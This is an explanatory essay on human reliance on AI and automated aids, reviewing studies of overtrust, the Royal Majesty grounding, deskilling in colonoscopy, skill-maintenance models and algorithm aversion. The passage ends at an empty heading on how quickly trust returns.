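The best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people less careful comes from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 job applications. For each application, they had to decide whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each one had a right answer.

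Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost perfect. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters judged four applications without AI and eight with their assigned AI, if any, learning the right answer each time. The main results come from another 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. They received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

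| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

(These figures adjust for differences between the recruiters and leave out 19 people who failed an attention check.)

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one. Recruiters with no AI spent about as long as those with the better AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI made recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel", but it would be more accurate to say that the worse AI slowed them down. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, didn't differ significantly between the two AI groups.

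The experiment doesn't show that the better AI led to worse decisions either. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the worse AI did somewhat better on a score that also took their confidence into account, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

The recruiters with the better AI also did not accept too much of its advice overall. The economist Jason Collins points out that they could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he argues that removing the recruiters from this task would have been better than making them more attentive. Radiologists had a similar problem in a study described by Wharton. The AI was better than about three-quarters of them, but on average they did no better with it than without it.

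Dell'Acqua's theory predicts that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, but it assumes that people who make an effort always get the right answer. Recruiters working without AI were right only 72% of the time. If people working carefully are less accurate than the AI, extra effort improves their decisions only when they can tell which of its recommendations to reject.

Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some". Those words may have affected people's effort as much as the accuracy figures did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. The paper was still unpublished when Collins wrote in December 2024.

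## Why are users most exposed in unusual cases?

Users mostly see an aid handle routine cases, so most of what they learn about it concerns those cases. The aid may be much more likely to get an unusual case wrong, and users have little evidence of how it handles such cases. Users who recognise that a case is unusual can still check the aid's answer, but many unusual cases look just like routine ones.

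### How much can a clean record establish?

Statisticians use a rule of thumb called the rule of three. After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With any higher failure rate, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty.

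| Successes with no failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The rule assumes that the user would have noticed a failure, so it gives no bound for someone who never checks. It also applies only to cases of the same kind as those the user has already seen.

Suppose an aid is right on 99% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and one case in 100 is unusual. A run of 300 cases contains about three unusual ones, and the aid gets all three right 22% of the time (0.6³). Three successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% on unusual cases. A user who sees them as part of a long good record may trust the aid on unusual cases far more than three successes justify.

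About 5% of users meet no unusual cases in their first 300, and 30%, including that 5%, get through those 300 without seeing the aid fail on an unusual case. It takes about 750 cases for the 30% to fall to 5%. By then a typical user has seen about ten errors, three of them in unusual cases. To learn from these errors, the user has to separate the unusual cases from the routine ones and notice that the aid failed on 3 of 7 or 8 unusual cases and only 7 of about 740 routine ones.

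### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought it was in the shipping lane, 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

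About an hour after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart at the connector. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not correct for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship off course by about half a mile an hour for more than 30 hours. Meanwhile, the map on the radar display showed the ship on its planned course.

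The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters, but it was in the chart room behind the main console. It had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not connected. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that marking.

The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass data, the two positions were almost identical, so the alarm could not detect this failure.

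The officers knew that the GPS could fail. They had seen brief episodes of what they called "chopping", when the map jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. From these episodes they had reason to expect a failure to be obvious, but the episodes were evidence only about failures of that kind.

Several cross-checks could have revealed the error:

- **Charts.** The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS.
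- **Loran-C.** This separate radio navigation system showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that it had agreed with the GPS to within about a mile at 5 and 6 pm. If the ship drifted steadily, the gap would already have been about 14 miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two.
- **Depth alarm.** Someone had left it on its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.
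- **Buoys.** The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away, and glare on the water prevented him from confirming it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- **Lookouts.** They reported high red lights, which ships in the lane can't normally see, and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing.

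The NTSB suggests that the officers may have considered a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, though it says elsewhere that the ship entered service only three years earlier, in June 1992. That explanation does not fit the second officer well, because he had joined the ship less than six weeks before and had stood watch alone for less than three weeks. If he trusted the GPS because of its long record, he must have learned of that record from his colleagues. The convincing map may have influenced him more than the record did.

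The investigators also blamed poor training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to respond to the warning signs. A single accident can't show how much each contributed. Even the ship's full record was weaker evidence of reliability than it must have seemed. If the ship had made a voyage every week for three years without a serious navigation failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2% per voyage. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that any earlier voyage had shown the crew what would happen if the antenna stayed disconnected for a day.

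### When an unusual case looks routine

The ship's officers had several signs that something was wrong, but people who ask an AI assistant a question may have none, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) deliberately created this situation in five experiments. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

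The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would have to guess. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model the questions, and in the others they saw wrong answers it had given earlier. They had to request the model's answer in every experiment except the last, where it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

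| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

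With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" and got far fewer answers right. They were also much more confident. In Experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

With money at stake, people consulted the AI a little less and were more accurate when they had access to it, but they still did badly. In Experiment 3, people with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI, so people with AI would have done better to decline every question.

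The fall in accuracy is the more important result. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. The fall in "I don't know" responses is harder to interpret. People who have just got an answer from a source they trust have less reason to say they don't know, and the same change would have been an improvement if the AI had been right.

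Participants did not know that the advice was wrong, so following it could still have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the error rules this out. If chatbots had usually answered their questions correctly, participants had some reason to expect the same here, since a question about a football shirt does not look difficult for an AI. Their past experience may have misled them because it came from a different kind of question.

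The experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. Newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) often got them right, although all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments also didn't include questions that the AI usually answered correctly for comparison. The results show that people can be badly exposed when an AI is unexpectedly unreliable, but not that they are less careful in those cases than in others.

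In a related set of experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

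The first experiment was run in a laboratory with 359 people. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A second experiment added a 30-second time limit, which reduced accuracy both with and without the chatbot. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments, including puzzles where they could have used the chatbot but didn't.

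| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. But these people were also much more accurate without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was 19 points lower than without it, compared with 12 points lower for people who had no rewards or feedback. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

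Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classify all of these cases as surrender. That figure is probably too high. Some people may have reached the wrong answer before consulting the chatbot, since it was the one that people find tempting anyway, and more than half of the answers in the first experiment were wrong even without a chatbot. Others may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and been convinced.

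Accuracy is a better measure of how much difference the advice made. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 46% of puzzles. If people who had a chatbot but ignored it did equally well, those who consulted a wrong chatbot must have solved about 19%. On this assumption, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, which is serious but much less than 73.

Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". They also don't test the effect of a good record, since the chatbot was wrong half the time from the start. People's confidence in it probably came from earlier experience with other chatbots. In the first experiment, people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident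 at the end.

People can fail to see where an AI's abilities end. The best-known demonstration is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. The AI made them faster and better at a set of product-development tasks. But on a business case designed to be beyond the model, about 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it. The researchers called the boundary of the AI's abilities a jagged frontier because tasks that seemed equally hard to a person could fall on either side of it. Models have improved enormously since then, so the experiment doesn't show which business problems AI can solve today. Its more lasting finding is that skilled professionals did worse with AI on a task in their own field.

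### What an average leaves out

Average accuracy does not show whether a system's failures follow a pattern that users could learn. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure several other properties of AI agents, including consistency and predictability. (They use "reliability" for these properties and "accuracy" for the share of tasks an agent gets right.)

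They measure consistency by running each task several times and calculating (2 × success rate − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average the results across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time across ten tasks. One always completes nine of them and always fails the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each task nine times out of ten, so its consistency is 0.64.

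The consistent agent is safer for users who know about the tenth task, because they can do it themselves, but it may be more dangerous for users who don't know about it. If the tenth task makes up only 1% of their work, they will typically see dozens of successes before the agent first fails. The inconsistent agent fails on about one routine task in ten, which gives its users a reason to keep checking.

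An agent is predictable to the extent that its stated confidence helps users anticipate its failures. Like a user's trust, that confidence can be calibrated on average and still be no different in unusual cases than in routine ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident in the success.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent. Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its actual success rate, had improved noticeably. Discrimination, how well that confidence separates correct results from wrong ones, had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where it was worse in some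 of the most recent models. An agent's confidence may therefore still be a poor guide to which results need checking.

Most models still performed well when researchers made the models' tools fail, but many did worse when researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A case can therefore be unusual for the agent even when the user thinks it is the same as the last one. These results come from two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and may not hold for later models.

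Users don't see some of a system's failures, so they can't count them when judging how reliable it is. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models mention a danger that nobody has asked about. Shin constructed 64 written descriptions of medical scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated serious finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that can compress the lungs and heart). When told to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the serious finding almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the serious finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

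More capable models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the finding when asked about the nodule, but only nine of its responses were usable for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely or never mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it at least 83% of the time, even when told to report nothing except the nodule.

The instruction to report only the nodule explains why the first four models never mentioned the finding in response to Shin's request. Following instructions is a weaker defence when the request was just for a detailed work-up, because a doctor who asks about a nodule has not asked the model to leave out a collapsed lung.

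The omission is also hard for a user to notice. In about nine cases out of ten, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the work-up that Shin had requested, so a doctor who compared the answer with the question would usually find nothing wrong and count the case as a success. No number of such successes can put an upper bound on the rate of omissions, because the rule of three works only if the user would have noticed a failure.

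Shin found that a second model could recover the missing findings when it received the original description and the first model's report and was told to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It caught all 24 omissions and raised a false alert on 3 of 24 scenarios with no hidden danger. By the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be about one in eight. That bound applies only to constructed descriptions like these, which other AI models scored, and not to real scans.

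## Does long reliance weaken the skill to catch errors?

Long reliance can probably weaken the skill to catch errors, especially in people who are still learning, but the best-known evidence that experts lose skill may reflect reduced attention instead.

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when designers automate an industrial process, they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are often the hardest, and automation takes away the everyday work that used to prepare the operator for them.

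An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time watching a machine do the job, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal after their own has weakened.

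Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. People also learn it mainly by acting and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, might therefore need the most spending on training. The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish how quickly any of this happens.

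### Lost skill or lost attention?

Someone who misses an error may have lost the ability to recognise it, or may simply not be looking. Bainbridge treated these as separate problems. Even a skilled and motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Skilled operators can also lose track of what the process is doing, and some at manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) traces a similar distinction, between awareness of the present situation and practised skill, to a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris.

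People who miss an aid's errors may have lost the skill to catch them or stopped paying attention. Practice restores skill and an alarm attracts attention, but neither does much for the other problem. Researchers could tell the two apart by taking the aid away and giving people plenty of time and a strong reason to do well. Those who had only stopped paying attention would recover at once, while those who had lost skill would need practice first.

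### Endoscopists in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors performed colonoscopies, using a camera to search patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

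Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall was uneven across centres, though some of the figures for each centre are calculated from the published counts.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on AI-free days |
| --- | --- | --- |
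| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Most of the fall came from the two centres that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result, but other differences may remain. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The busier doctors may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they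 spent looking.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, so trials may exaggerate its benefit. But the same figures would appear if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were still practising without AI, doing about four-fifths as many unassisted colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. To rule out other changes over time, they also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument applies equally to rapid deskilling. They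 cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marker might keep searching less when the AI is off.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable AI may spend less effort spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though they were too rare for this to be conclusive. Three of the study's researchers replied alongside the letter that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions. According to Bauer (2026) in *The Institutional Window*, the paper now carries a correction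 restoring a variable that the analysis had left out.

### What happened when the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial with a different design found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

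| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance differed significantly before and after using the AI. For the experienced doctors, the result is still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors did rely on it, but their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Counting only larger polyps would also miss any decline in finding small ones.

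The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill, although doctors could also have lost some skill and regained it during the final phase.

Other colonoscopy studies also suggest that using AI does not weaken doctors' skills. *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026 by researchers defending a long-term study, states that doctors' detection without AI did not decline and that there was no evidence of deskilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but it studied only six doctors. The Polish result is therefore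 an early warning that later research has not confirmed.

### People who never learn the skill

Evidence from students gives firmer support to Bainbridge's worry about later generations. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, describe an experiment in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but scored below classmates who had never had the tutor once it was taken away. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor that gave hints but not answers eliminated the decline. The harm seems to have come from getting the answers without working them out.

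A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found a similar gap among people who could choose whether to ask for help. Those who asked an AI later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so this doesn't show that the help caused the gap. But predictions based on people's earlier scores overestimated how fast the AI users would work alone by 0.22 items a minute and underestimated everyone else by 0.15. An employer who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted work could easily overestimate the trainee's skill in the same way.

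### What can workers say about their own thinking?

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in office and professional work. They collected 936 examples of tasks and asked whether people had thought critically about each one, and whether AI had made that thinking easier or harder. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many described a shift from producing material to checking it and fitting it into their work.

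The survey measured how much critical thinking people remembered doing, not how well they could do it, though it is often treated as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. It did not test anyone's skill or question the same people before and after they adopted AI. The direction of cause is also unclear. Confidence in the AI may make people think less, or people may trust it most on routine tasks that need little thought. Reporting less effort is not a bad sign in itself, since people use the tools largely to save effort.

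Self-reports are more useful for explaining why people don't check. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants hadn't thought to, some lacked time or didn't see it as their job, and some couldn't improve an answer on an unfamiliar subject. Only the last group lacked the skill. However, people are bad at judging a gradual decline in their own skills, and *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that practitioners often play down how much skill they have lost.

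### How much practice does it take to keep a skill?

Singh and colleagues built a model in which a firm decides how much of the work to route through a worker who is less capable than its AI. Call that share h. The AI fails with probability p, the worker learns at rate f and forgets at rate g, and "gap" is the difference between the AI's ability and the worker's. In each period:

skill lost = g × (1 − h) × (1 − p) × gap

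skill gained = f × h × p × (1 − p) × gap

The worker forgets when the AI works and nobody involves them. They learn from being involved, but only in proportion to how often the AI fails, because failures give them practice. (The 1 − p in the second line is there because a worker also needs some good output to learn from.) Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which happens when

h = g ÷ (f × p + g)

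If f is 1 and g is 0.1, the worker needs to be involved in 50% of the work when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. As the AI improves, workers need their skill less often but have to be involved in more of the work to keep it.

These percentages are illustrations, because nobody has good measurements of f and g. *The enrichment paradox* uses a different model to estimate rates of forgetting for several kinds of work, with the Polish colonoscopy result as one of its data points. It acknowledges that fitting a rate to a single measurement leaves no way to test the fit. If the Polish doctors stopped looking carefully but still knew how, the estimate based on their results doesn't measure forgetting.

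### Does checking a correct answer teach anything?

The steep rise from 50% to 91% depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Bauer tests this by supposing that checking a correct output teaches some fraction k of what a failure teaches. The formula becomes

h = g ÷ (f × (k + p × (1 − k)) + g)

The table keeps f at 1 and g at 0.1.

| What a correct output teaches, compared with a failure | AI fails 10% of the time | 1% | 0.1% |
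| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| A tenth as much | 34% | 48% | 50% |
| Half as much | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| As much | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The required share still rises as the AI improves unless correct outputs teach as much as failures. But if they teach even a tenth as much, it never exceeds 50%, however reliable the AI becomes. Bauer's own example is radiology, where the required share falls from 92% to 67% if correct outputs teach half as much. (Bauer chose the radiology figures partly by judgement, so neither percentage is a measurement.)

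Bauer thinks the true value of k is low, citing an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

 That experiment shows that people follow wrong suggestions, which is a different matter from how much they learn by checking right ones.

Whether checking an AI's answers maintains skill probably depends on how people check. People who make their own diagnosis before comparing it with a correct AI's get practice and feedback, which they miss if they just glance at the answer and approve it. Bainbridge's operators were similar, in that they could copy numbers into a log without noticing what they were. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) builds its model around this idea, with skill growing through the worker's effort and fading at a constant rate. In that model, a reliable AI need not erode skill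 as long as people keep making an effort.

Singh and colleagues' measure of involvement covers reviewing and verifying as well as hands-on work, so the 91% isn't the share of cases that people must do by hand. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided gets practice whether or not the AI would have read it correctly, so the learning from such cases shouldn't shrink as the AI improves.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It assumes that workers notice every failure and take over, but people can't learn from errors they never notice. If workers notice only half of the failures and learn nothing from correct outputs, the required share at a 10% failure rate rises from 50% to 67%. The model also assumes that workers at least as good as the AI never lose skill, so it ignores possible skill loss among the experts best placed to catch the AI's mistakes. And it treats skill as a single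 quantity, although someone could stay good at routine cases and still be out of practice on unusual ones.

Employers may not want to pay for all this practice. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't move elsewhere has less reason to maintain their skills as its AI becomes more reliable, because it will need those skills less often. Keeping people involved in 91% of the work would also lose much of the benefit of an AI that is right 99% of the time. Deliberate practice on difficult cases could be cheaper, because people could learn without waiting for the AI to fail.

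## What happens after users see the system fail?

When users see a system fail, they may stop using it even when it is still better than the alternative. Or they may be careful for a while and then trust it as much as before, without learning which cases it gets wrong.

The earlier aid is right on 99% of routine cases but only 60% of the 1 in 100 that are unusual, so it makes 139 errors in 10,000 cases. Suppose its user, working alone, is right on 90% of both kinds. A user who sees one of the aid's errors and stops using it will make about 1,000 errors. A user who takes over only the unusual cases cuts the total to 109, but must first learn that the aid does worse on those cases. Checking the next 20 cases after a failure is unlikely to reveal this, because there is only an 18% chance that any of them will be unusual.

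### Giving up on a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing a statistical model make mistakes puts people off using it. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They had to use details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked against their classmates. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on ten of the model's predictions or ten of their own, with $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

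People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The same happened when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. Of the people who had seen both sets of results, 83% had seen the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

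Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen no results with people who had seen only the model's results or only the human's.

| Task and human forecaster | Model: no results seen | Model: results seen | Human: no results seen | Human: results seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
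| Airlines, oneself | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airlines, oneself (larger repeat) | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The table mostly supports this, but the gap is fairly small in the last row, where confidence fell by 0.32 for the other person and 0.44 for the model. People may be more forgiving of themselves than of humans in general.

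Anyone who had expected the model to do better had good reason to lose confidence in it. In the first study, its predictions would have earned an average of $1.78 out of $10, so it missed the target more than four times in five. People's mistake was in how they compared the model with themselves. Their own predictions would have earned only $1.38, yet after seeing the model's results they were about equally confident in both, and most of those who rated the two equally bet on themselves.

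These studies are a poor guide to how people react to a single failure in a long record of good performance. Almost all the model's predictions were off by some amount, so nobody saw a model that was nearly always right.

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. That may keep them from abandoning a good model, but it doesn't help them identify which forecasts need changing.

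Explaining the errors can bring people back too. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they weren't warranted. Knowing the reason for an error may make it seem like an exception, which helps only if the error is in fact exceptional.

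### When someone catches the mistake

Sometimes another person or system catches a mistake before it does harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects trust in a human expert and in an AI that checks the expert's work. Their 157 participants played students planning their courses with a simulated human advisor. For about half, the advisor at first missed an invalid course. The advisor then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the AI. The final schedule was always correct.

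When no AI was involved, the advisor's mistake reduced average trust in the advisor from 85 to 64 out of 100, even though the advisor had corrected it. When the advisor asked the AI for a check, trust in the advisor fell from 83 to 67. Trust in the AI didn't change detectably, even when the AI had just caught the mistake.

A human lost about 20 points for one corrected mistake, which complicates the idea that people forgive humans more readily than machines. But the AI never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't directly compare reactions to human and machine errors. Participants also couldn't see how the AI had found the problem, and one correct warning is weak evidence that a system is reliable, so it may have been reasonable for them not to trust it more.

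The AI may have reduced the mistake's effect on participants' willingness to use the advisor again. On a 7-point scale, the mistake lowered their rated likelihood of doing so by 2.0 points without AI, 1.2 points when the advisor consulted the AI and 0.6 points when the AI stepped in automatically. However, the differences between these drops could be due to chance.

### How quickly does trust come back?

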